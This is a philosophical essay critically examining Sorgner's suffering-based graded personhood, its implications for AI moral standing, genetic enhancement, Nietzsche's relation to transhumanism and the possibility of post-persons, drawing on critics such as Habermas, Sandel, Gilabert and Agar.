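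To extend moral standing to machines that may have no consciousness, Sorgner needs a kind of suffering that does not require consciousness. He appeals to the "invisible gorilla" experiment, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, in which people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Sorgner says the gorilla was still in the viewers' "cognitive field", and he infers that cognition can occur without consciousness. If some cognition is non-conscious and some suffering is cognitive, he suggests, an AI with sensors might suffer without being conscious. Umbrello and Sorgner (2019), in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, had already applied this idea to embodied AI, drawing on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's concept of nonconscious cognition.

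The experiment is weak evidence even for non-conscious cognition, since the viewers who missed the gorilla may hardly have processed it. Blindsight is better evidence. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they cannot see an object, yet point to it far more accurately than they would by guessing. But the conclusion about suffering does not follow. Some athletes are children and some millionaires are athletes, but this does not prove that any millionaires are children. The kind of cognition that makes humiliation painful may always be conscious, since someone who never notices an insult is not hurt by it.

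Sorgner's best candidate for pain without consciousness is the foetus in the last months of pregnancy. He doubts that it is conscious, because wakefulness begins only after birth. But sleeping people can be terrified by a dream, so a sleeping foetus might be conscious too. It might also feel nothing, because nerves can detect damage without causing pain. In either case, the foetus would not be an example of pain without consciousness.

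Sorgner first says that it "may make sense" to speak of non-conscious suffering in a machine, but a page later he concludes that neither sentience nor self-consciousness is necessary for being in pain. His evidence supports at most the first claim, and even that has a problem. A program that records bad reviews of itself and adjusts its behaviour has, in a sense, registered that people do not value it. If that is enough for cognitive suffering, a lot of ordinary software suffers. If it is not enough, the obvious thing missing is feeling bad about the reviews, and then suffering requires consciousness.

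It is also unclear why the machine needs sensors. Sorgner says an AI without a body would have no access to cognitive input. But a chatbot receives text, and people often humiliate one another with words alone.

In the same paper, Sorgner discusses a sex robot that acts as if it refuses. He denies that using it amounts to rape, because the robot does not suffer and has neither consciousness nor self-consciousness, so no person is harmed. This is sensible for present robots. On his own theory, however, the lack of consciousness should not matter, and the verdict would depend only on whether the robot could grasp that someone was treating it with contempt.

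Sorgner wrote in 2020 that no known digital entity could recognise cognitive pain, and that further discussion would therefore be speculative. In his chapter in the 2024 volume edited by Vogt and Frankenreiter, he says most transhumanists want to extend personhood to non-human living beings, but he does not make the same claim about machines.

Researchers still have no accepted test for sentience in AI. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compiled a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no AI system then was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Behaviour is a poor guide, because language models learn from human writing how people describe being hurt. In 2021 the computer scientist Karsten Wendland, interviewed for heise online's *Missing Link*, distinguished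 a future in which machines become conscious from one in which people only believe that they have.

Some philosophers also doubt that consciousness is the right criterion for moral standing. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Andreas Mogensen is investigating whether a being could matter morally without any subjective experience. Having goals that others can frustrate might be enough. This would be a more promising argument for Sorgner than an appeal to unfelt suffering, but he would have to give up suffering as his criterion.

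### Five cases

The table compares the traditional idea of human dignity with Singer's criterion, taken in Singer's own sense of sentience, and with Sorgner's.

| | Human dignity | Singer's criterion | Sorgner's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early embryo | Full dignity if it already counts as a human being, which defenders dispute | No standing, because it cannot feel | No standing, because it cannot suffer |
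| Newborn | Full dignity | Its pain counts equally, but it is not yet a person | Some standing, lower than an older child's |
| Adult chimpanzee | None | A person, if self-conscious | A person, at a level that depends on its capacity to suffer |
| Person without bodily pain | Full dignity | A person | A person, at a level that depends on other kinds of suffering |
| Embodied AI | None | No standing unless it can feel | None in 2020, but possible personhood if it can suffer cognitively |

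Chimpanzees would gain the most if people gave up the idea of human dignity. Courts have occasionally moved in this direction, and Sorgner mentions one in Argentina that granted an orangutan the status of a person. His own practical proposals are much milder. In the 2024 chapter, he puts his hopes in meat grown without slaughter, which Singapore allows shops and restaurants to sell, and in cheese made with genetically modified yeast. He says bans, taxes and campaigns will be unnecessary if the alternatives are good enough.

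This is an odd position for someone who thinks that some animals are persons and that it is wrong to harm a person directly, since nobody would leave the protection of human persons to consumer demand. Sorgner could reply that most farm animals rank too low to be persons, but he does not say how high an animal must rank to be one. Markus Vogt, who answers him in the same volume, welcomes the use of gene editing to reduce the burden on animals and the environment. But he considers cultured meat half-hearted because it keeps people fixated on the taste of meat when good fruit and vegetables would be cheaper. Vogt wants to keep human beings at the centre of ethics while taking much more account of the natural world on which they depend.

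### Measurement, newborns and rank

Sorgner's levels require a way of comparing bodily, emotional and cognitive suffering, and he admits that none exists. He suggests starting with people who feel no bodily pain. Researchers could study what happens in them when they suffer cognitively and then look for comparable data in advanced AI.

Such a study might teach us about people, but it would be hard to apply to machines. Researchers know which brain activity goes with distress because people can tell them when they are distressed. A machine has no brain to compare, and its reports of distress may only repeat what it has learned from human texts. Until someone solves this problem, nobody can say whether an android should rank above a chimpanzee, below it or not at all.

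Even a working measure of the capacity to suffer would leave another problem. Some adults are far more sensitive than others, so if standing rises with this capacity, they should have a higher standing than less sensitive adults. Sorgner speaks of several levels of personhood, so he could place all ordinary adults in one broad band, as Rawls did with his circle. But then he needs a reason for drawing the band there, and newborns may still fall below it.

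Discussing Singer, Sorgner asks whom we should save if we had to choose between an elephant and a newborn with a severe mental disability. He says that Singer's theory clearly favours the elephant. He finds this result problematic, largely because many enlightened people reject it. Yet he also considers Singer's reasoning quite conclusive, and he suggests that our reaction may come from a human-centred culture and could change.

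Sorgner's own theory seems to lead to the same choice, since he thinks that self-awareness increases the capacity to suffer and that newborns live mainly in the present. This is a bigger problem for him than for Singer, who can say that popular opinion is mistaken. Sorgner bases his criterion on a widely shared judgement, but so is the judgement that a disabled baby matters as much as anyone else. If he may dismiss that judgement as a product of culture, others may dismiss the judgement that suffering should determine standing for the same reason.

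Critical posthumanists, who want to overcome the sharp divisions between mind and body and between humans and animals, raise other objections. Some of them object that an ethics based on suffering introduces a new essence that marks out those who matter. Sorgner replies that his criterion is only a current agreement. They also suspect that such an ethics again divides the world into the good and the monsters, and he answers that suffering comes in many degrees.

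He accepts their remaining criticism, that he creates a new hierarchy, but argues that nobody can do without one because every decision involves preferring one action to others. But preferring an action is different from ranking the beings it affects. A doctor with one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients has to choose who gets it, but she can toss a coin without thinking that either patient has a higher standing.

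### Rights without human supremacy

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka also rejects human superiority but does not replace it with a scale of persons. According to Gilabert's summary, Kymlicka's 2018 article "Human Rights Without Human Supremacism" argues that basing human rights on our superiority to animals is bad for people as well as animals. Psychologists have found that contempt for animals is linked to contempt for vulnerable groups of people and helps cause it. And if rights depend on language or moral autonomy, the rights of infants and people with cognitive disabilities are left "hanging by a thread".

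Kymlicka prefers to start from basic interests, such as safety and food, and the usual threats to them, which institutions then have a duty to prevent. This approach protects newborns well, because they have strong interests and are extremely vulnerable, whatever they understand about their future. Many animals have some of the same interests.

Gilabert accepts most of Kymlicka's criticism but wants to keep the word "dignity". He objects that an interest does not by itself create a right. A runner has an interest in winning a race, but the other runners do not owe her the victory. Gilabert thinks interests ground rights when they are connected with the valuable capacities that give an individual dignity. These capacities include sentience, empathy, creativity and practical reasoning, and an individual needs only some of them. Newborns and dogs therefore have dignity, and a robot capable of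 feeling and acting could have it too. Gilabert's conception of dignity does not set humans apart from everything else, so Sorgner's argument that humans differ from animals only by degree does not count against it.

Gilabert's list also covers cases that a theory based only on suffering misses. Sorgner would give no moral standing to a being that enjoyed its life and made plans but could not suffer, while Gilabert could recognise its dignity. Gilabert warns against reducing dignity to freedom from humiliation. He imagines badly paid workers whose employers show them no contempt and who believe that they deserve their wages. These workers recognise nothing humiliating in their treatment, but their employers are still violating their rights.

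Gilabert still faces the problem of rank. If a wildfire threatened a human being and a dog and we could save only one, he would save the human, because he thinks human dignity involves more valuable capacities. But he refuses to compare two humans in this way and calls such a comparison "odious". He admits that these judgements may conflict and leaves the matter unresolved. Sorgner's theory is vulnerable to the same difficulty, but Gilabert is more open about it.

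In a 2015 lecture included in Vogt and Frankenreiter's volume, the German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin defends a humanism based on reasons. Like Sorgner, he distrusts theories that present values as facts about human nature. His example is the drafting of the Basic Law, when opponents of equal rights for women appealed to the natural order of the sexes instead of defending their own values openly. Nida-Rümelin starts instead from the fact that people everywhere ask one another for reasons and hold one another responsible. Following the British philosopher Peter Strawson, he asks what this practice presupposes, and answers that people can weigh reasons, are free to act on them and are responsible for what they do.

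This humanism does not require an immaterial soul, but it conflicts with Sorgner's naturalism because Nida-Rümelin denies that science could fully explain reasons as causes. He argues from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. Since he takes causal processes to be algorithmic, he infers that reasoning cannot be a causal process. The argument would also count against reasoning in digital computers, but it is unconvincing because there is no evidence that human beings can decide every such statement either.

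Newborns and chimpanzees do not exchange reasons, so Nida-Rümelin's account better explains why we hold adults responsible than why we should protect infants. Gilabert says a being must be capable of moral reasoning to have duties, but not to have rights, so a newborn has rights without duties. An AI that could act on moral reasons but felt nothing might have duties to others but no claim to protection from suffering.

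## Enhancement and posthumans

If humans have no fixed essence that sets them apart from the rest of nature, someone who alters her body or her genes violates nothing sacred. Sorgner holds that people have a right to act freely as long as they don't harm another person, because people need different things to lead a fulfilled life. He derives further freedoms from this right, including morphological freedom (to change one's own body), procreative freedom (to have children and choose how to have them), and educative freedom (to choose how to bring them up).

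Some defenders of dignity would restrict even what people do to their own bodies. Rosenkranzová accepts implants and other biotechnology that restore health or preserve life, but not those that only help someone get a better job or fight a war. She thinks that people who pursue perfection without limits turn themselves into instruments. Sorgner distrusts this kind of distinction. In *Übermensch*, a review of Sorgner's book of the same name, Tuncel reports that Sorgner sees only a thin line between therapy and enhancement. Vaccination supports this view, since it gives healthy people a resistance they did not have before.

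Procreative and educative freedom are harder to defend, because they give parents power over someone else. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, Sorgner (2009) distinguishes "autonomous" eugenics, in which adults choose enhancements for themselves, from "heteronomous" eugenics, in which the state or parents choose for others. He condemns eugenics by the state, as in the Third Reich, but thinks parents may choose enhancements for their children, so he has to show that their choice does not harm the child.

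### Steered organisms

Sorgner argues that technology has always shaped humans. He derives "cyborg" from the Greek word for a helmsman and defines it as a steered or upgraded organism. In *What society for our posthuman future?*, a discussion of Sorgner's book *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, Ghiman (2022) explains that upbringing fits this definition because parents and teachers steer children, whose first upgrades are language and reason. On this view, implanting a chip continues a very old practice of upgrading humans.

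This is a good reply to someone who rejects a technology because it is unnatural. It does not help anyone decide which upgrades are acceptable, because learning to speak and carrying a tracking chip both count as upgrades. Sorgner is enthusiastic about chips. Engineers use sensors to find aircraft parts that are likely to fail and replace them before they do, and he hopes doctors will monitor bodies the same way. He admits that others could use the data against the patient. But he also writes that "Smart Cities need upgraded people", and a defender of negative freedom ought to say what happens to people who refuse to be upgraded.

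Ghiman thinks the definition should have led Sorgner to say more about society, since society steers us. He finds it odd that Sorgner welcomes deep changes to human biology but treats utopian plans for society as taboo. Ghiman suspects that Sorgner regards liberal democracy as the last stage of social development. This is not quite fair, because Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, denies that any political system is final and recommends moving between libertarian and social democratic policies as problems arise. Sorgner also has a reason to treat biology and society differently. Adults who alter themselves take the risk themselves, while a planner imposes it on everybody, though this reason does not cover parents who alter their children.

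### Choosing a school and editing an embryo

Sorgner calls education and genetic enhancement "structurally analogous" and concludes that we should judge them by the same standards. For example, one mother might send her daughter to a school known for its music. Another might have doctors edit an embryo, or select one from several, so that her daughter will have an exceptional ear for music, though no one knows how to do this at present.

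Sorgner points out that both mothers decide for a child who cannot yet decide for herself, and that doing nothing would also influence her. The alternative to genetic choice is "genetic roulette", and the alternative to education is the life of Kaspar Hauser, a German youth who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. Both decisions can have lasting effects, though a grown child can sometimes undo either. Since the law requires parents to educate their children, Sorgner thinks they may in some cases also have a duty to enhance them.

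Jürgen Habermas rejected this comparison in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). According to Sorgner, he had two main objections. The first is that a child whose parents chose her genes will feel more pushed in a certain direction than a child whose genes came about by chance. The second is that a child can resist her upbringing and change its results, but she cannot change her genes.

Sorgner answers the first objection by agreeing with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom that chance has no special moral merit. He adds that most parents love their children and will usually choose better than a lottery would. He answers the second by arguing that Habermas is wrong about both genes and education. The effects of genes can sometimes be changed in adulthood. In 2007 surgeons in London gave gene therapy to Robert Johnson, a 23-year-old with an inherited form of blindness, and his sight improved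 modestly. Sorgner also imagines an adult who dislikes the eye colour his parents selected and has doctors silence the gene with small pieces of RNA. Education can also be permanent. Aristotle thought a settled character was impossible to lose, and few people unlearn their mother tongue or how to ride a bicycle.

Sorgner is right that neither education nor genetic alteration is always reversible or always irreversible. Medicine has also moved in his direction, since British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. But silencing a gene in an adult does not undo what the gene did while her brain was forming. His evidence about education is mixed too. He cites post-traumatic stress and obsessional neurosis, which he says is cured in only 10 to 15 per cent of patients. These cases show that childhood events can do permanent damage, but that does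 not support giving parents another way to cause it.

He adds that education may change which genes are active, and that children might inherit some of these changes. The biologists he relies on, Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, say that there is little hard evidence. Even good evidence would make little moral difference, since a beating may also change the activity of a child's genes and nobody would defend it on that ground.

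Habermas has a better argument than the one about reversibility. A girl who hates the music school can argue with her mother, who has to give reasons and may give in, but she cannot argue with a genetic edit that doctors made before she was born. Sorgner could answer that she cannot argue with chance either, and that parents shape a baby long before it can object. For Habermas, however, it matters that another person intended the result, since someone may accept bad luck and still resent a person who planned their life.

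The strength of this argument depends on what the mother changes. A daughter given a good musical ear can still choose a career outside music. An edit that made her want nothing except music would be much worse, as would a school that had the same effect. Habermas accepted genetic treatment of serious diseases because we can assume that the child would later agree to it. According to Tuncel, Sorgner also asks which interventions children would accept once they have grown up. The two men are closer on this point than their dispute suggests, although Habermas doubted that parents could know whether even a better memory would benefit their child.

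The American philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with the parents' attitude. In *Transhumanist Nietzsche?* (2025), Horvath and Lovász describe his view that good parents accept children as they come and remain open to "the unbidden". Sandel thinks talents are partly gifts, and that people owe something to their families and communities for them. He fears that people who design their children will lose their humility and see talents only as achievements.

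In a 2016 reply to Sandel, Sorgner argues that talents have never been purely gifts or purely achievements, because they do not develop without practice and teaching. He finds it inconsistent to praise some ways of shaping a child through education while condemning every genetic way. He also warns that too much unconditional love can contribute to narcissistic personality disorder, and wants parents to be truthful with their children and demand something of them. This last point does not count against Sandel, who agrees that parents should improve their children as well as accept them.

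The comparison with education can also count against enhancement. Sandel associates genetic enhancement with "hyper-parenting", the anxious management of a child's whole life, and objects to both. *Posthuman oder Übermensch. War Nietzsche ein Transhumanist?* also uses the analogy to argue against genetic manipulation. If two practices are alike, we should treat them alike, but we could still approve or disapprove of both. Sorgner has to show that enhancement resembles an ordinary good school, while Sandel has to show that it always resembles the worst kind of cramming. That seems unlikely for an edit that strengthened a child's immune system, for example.

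Sorgner's own test of harm gives different results for selecting an embryo and editing one. He discusses two deaf women who chose a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf child. He says they harmed no one, and there is a good argument for this. With another donor they would have had a different child, so this child's only alternative was never to exist. But Sorgner adds that they could in theory have used a hearing donor and changed the genes to cause deafness. In that case, a child who would otherwise have been able to hear would be deaf because of them.

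Sorgner replies that the child could later get an implant, but people born deaf usually benefit much less from one as adults than as small children. The edit could harm the child even if an embryo is not yet a person, just as a builder who leaves a staircase unsafe can injure someone born after the house was finished. Sorgner's best defence is that deaf people can live well and that the hearing majority should not decide for them what a good life is. That may be true of deafness, but it would not excuse an edit that caused constant pain.

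### Was Nietzsche a transhumanist?

Sorgner became known among transhumanists for a claim about their movement's intellectual debt to Nietzsche. In 2005 Bostrom had written that transhumanism had only "surface-level similarities" with Nietzsche. He thought Nietzsche wanted personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not technological change. He considered transhumanists at least as close to John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche, because they care about individual liberty and everyone's welfare.

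In a 2009 article, Sorgner argues that Nietzsche's overhuman and the transhumanists' posthuman are fundamentally alike. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard human nature as unfinished and values as changeable, respect science, and want people to surpass themselves. On Sorgner's reading, "higher humans" such as Goethe develop their abilities as far as our species allows, and when there are enough of them, an evolutionary step can produce the overhuman. The overhuman thus resembles the posthuman of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, which belongs to a new species. It does not match Bostrom's posthuman, who may still be human but has at least one capacity far above the present maximum. Sorgner also thinks Nietzsche can offer something transhumanists lack, a way for people who no longer believe in an afterlife to find meaning in being ancestors of the overhuman.

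Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom. Transhumanists want to make the world better by widely accepted standards, such as health, happiness and long life, while Nietzsche despised improvers of humanity and wanted to overturn those standards. Hauskeller argues that the overhuman is a rare individual, not a member of a future race, and notes that Nietzsche called the ruthless Cesare Borgia a kind of overhuman. Such a person would want to live the same life again, with all its pain. Hauskeller finds this idea, Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, contrary to transhumanist optimism.

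In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, Max More (2010) defends the connection between Nietzsche and transhumanism. More wrote some of the founding texts of modern transhumanism, and he says that Nietzsche directly influenced them. But he concedes that he borrowed selectively from Nietzsche and that eternal recurrence cannot be reconciled with transhumanism. He also says that a transhumanist may just as well be a utilitarian.

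In his reply, Sorgner insists that Nietzsche meant the overhuman in an evolutionary sense. He cites pages 226 to 232 of *Menschenwürde nach Nietzsche*, which he says describe how education could widen the gap between active and passive people until a new species emerges. Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, agrees with Sorgner that Nietzsche cared about enhancing human beings, but denies that the overhuman is a new species. Sorgner also argues that Nietzsche would have approved of genetic technology, because he favoured education and the two are analogous. This is the weakest step in Sorgner's argument, because someone can favour one of two similar things and dislike the other, and Nietzsche never had to consider genetic engineering.

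Horvath and Lovász treat *amor fati*, the love of fate, as the central issue in the dispute. Because Nietzsche wanted to see what is necessary as beautiful and to wage no war against what is ugly, they conclude that he could not have joined a movement that refuses to accept human limits. They accuse Sorgner of choosing the passages from Nietzsche that suit him.

Their conclusion is too strong. Nietzsche was ill for much of his adult life, and love of fate did not stop him from taking medicines and moving to better climates. Love of fate concerns what is necessary, and technology may show that a limit was not necessary. Horvath and Lovász also quote a passage in *Beyond Good and Evil* about ending the rule of chance through "breeding and cultivation", and admit that its eugenic implications are difficult to avoid. They are more convincing about suffering, which Nietzsche did not think we should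 try to abolish. Sorgner builds his ethics on the judgement that less suffering is desirable, which puts him much closer to Mill than to Nietzsche on this point.

The case for enhancement does not depend on the outcome of this argument, because if adults may change their own bodies when they harm nobody, they may do so whether or not Nietzsche would have approved. Sorgner rejects Nietzsche's politics, in which most people work so that a few can create culture. If he lost the argument, he would mainly have to give up the claim that the overhuman gives enhancement a meaning.

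### Risks to other people

Nyholm discusses Sorgner's *On Transhumanism*, published in German in 2016 and in English in 2020. He finds Sorgner's "weak" transhumanism so mild that many people who would never call themselves transhumanists could accept it, although the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Weak transhumanists value anaesthetics, vaccines and antibiotics and favour more money for biotechnology, and Nyholm sees more danger in what Sorgner leaves out.

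The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human emotions evolved for life in small groups, so people respond badly to global threats such as climate change. They want researchers to develop drugs or other treatments that would make people morally better. Sorgner objects that such treatments would have to be used worldwide, against some people's will, and that this would be totalitarian. Nyholm shares the worry about coercion but points out that Sorgner criticizes the proposal without saying whether Persson and Savulescu are right about the threat.

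Nyholm's main example is artificial intelligence. People tend to treat AI systems as if they were human and misjudge what they can do. Even a simple system can be dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and nuclear war may have been avoided only because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and broke protocol. AI also uses a lot of energy, which contributes to climate change. Nyholm notes that Sorgner draws on Bostrom's early, optimistic essays but does not engage with *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

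Sorgner could accept much of this without giving up his principles. The rule against harming others already supports strict safety laws, because a company that risks other people's lives is doing more than exercising its own freedom. Such laws would not require anyone to take a drug that changes her character. But he would need to count risks as well as direct harms, and his 2020 paper concentrates on direct harm.

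### Could enhanced beings outrank people?

Sorgner recognises one social danger, that a purely libertarian transhumanism could lead to a "genetic divide", as in the film *Gattaca*, where employers reject people whose parents did not select their genes. He argues that equality should carry more weight once such a split threatens. This is sensible, but graded personhood undermines it. If moral standing rises with the capacity to suffer, and some enhanced beings can suffer more than we can, their higher rank would not be unjust.

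In 2020 Sorgner considered a "hyperautonomous" being, whose powers of reasoning exceed ours. Better reasoning might bring more cognition and therefore more cognitive suffering. He left open whether such a being would be a person, a post-person (a being with higher moral standing than a person) or neither. The answer would depend on how its cognitive pain compares with emotional pain, and nobody can yet measure this.

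Sorgner's criterion also favors the wrong enhancements. Hauskeller mentions the transhumanist David Pearce, who regards lifelong well-being as a basic human right. On Sorgner's theory, a woman who followed Pearce and had doctors remove her capacity to suffer would lose her moral standing, and someone made more sensitive to humiliation would rank above her.

Other philosophers have asked whether post-persons are possible. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that personhood is most plausibly a threshold, as in Rawls's circle. On this view, any being that can respond to reasons and answer for what it does has the full standing of a person. Buchanan still worried that enhanced people might deny others some of their rights, for example by setting a higher standard of competence for taking part in politics.

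Nicholas Agar thinks post-persons, beings with a higher moral standing than persons, are probably possible. He argued in 2013 that persons have a higher standing than animals that merely feel, and that we have no good reason to assume the scale stops with us. We may be unable to imagine what would justify a higher standing, just as a sheep cannot understand what justifies ours. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit, much as researchers now sacrifice animals for ours.

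Sorgner's theory uses a scale with no upper limit, the feature that worries Agar, but Sorgner does not share Agar's conclusion. He writes that he can hardly wait for the posthuman future. He offers no safeguard for the people whom post-persons would outrank. Ordinary humans would still be persons, so his rule against harming persons would still cover them, but he does not say who should get the medicine when a person and a post-person both need it, though his ranking implies that the post-person should.

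Sorgner could borrow Buchanan's threshold, but then he would have to give up the principle that a greater capacity to suffer always brings a higher standing. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Transhumanismus und liberale Demokratie* (2026), Dirk Lüddecke argues that transhumanism has no concept of the dignity of the person and is therefore incompatible with liberal democracy. This charge is too sweeping to apply to Sorgner, who defends liberal democracy throughout his work. But dignity in Kant's sense does not come in degrees, so a cleverer or more sensitive being could not have more of it than we do.
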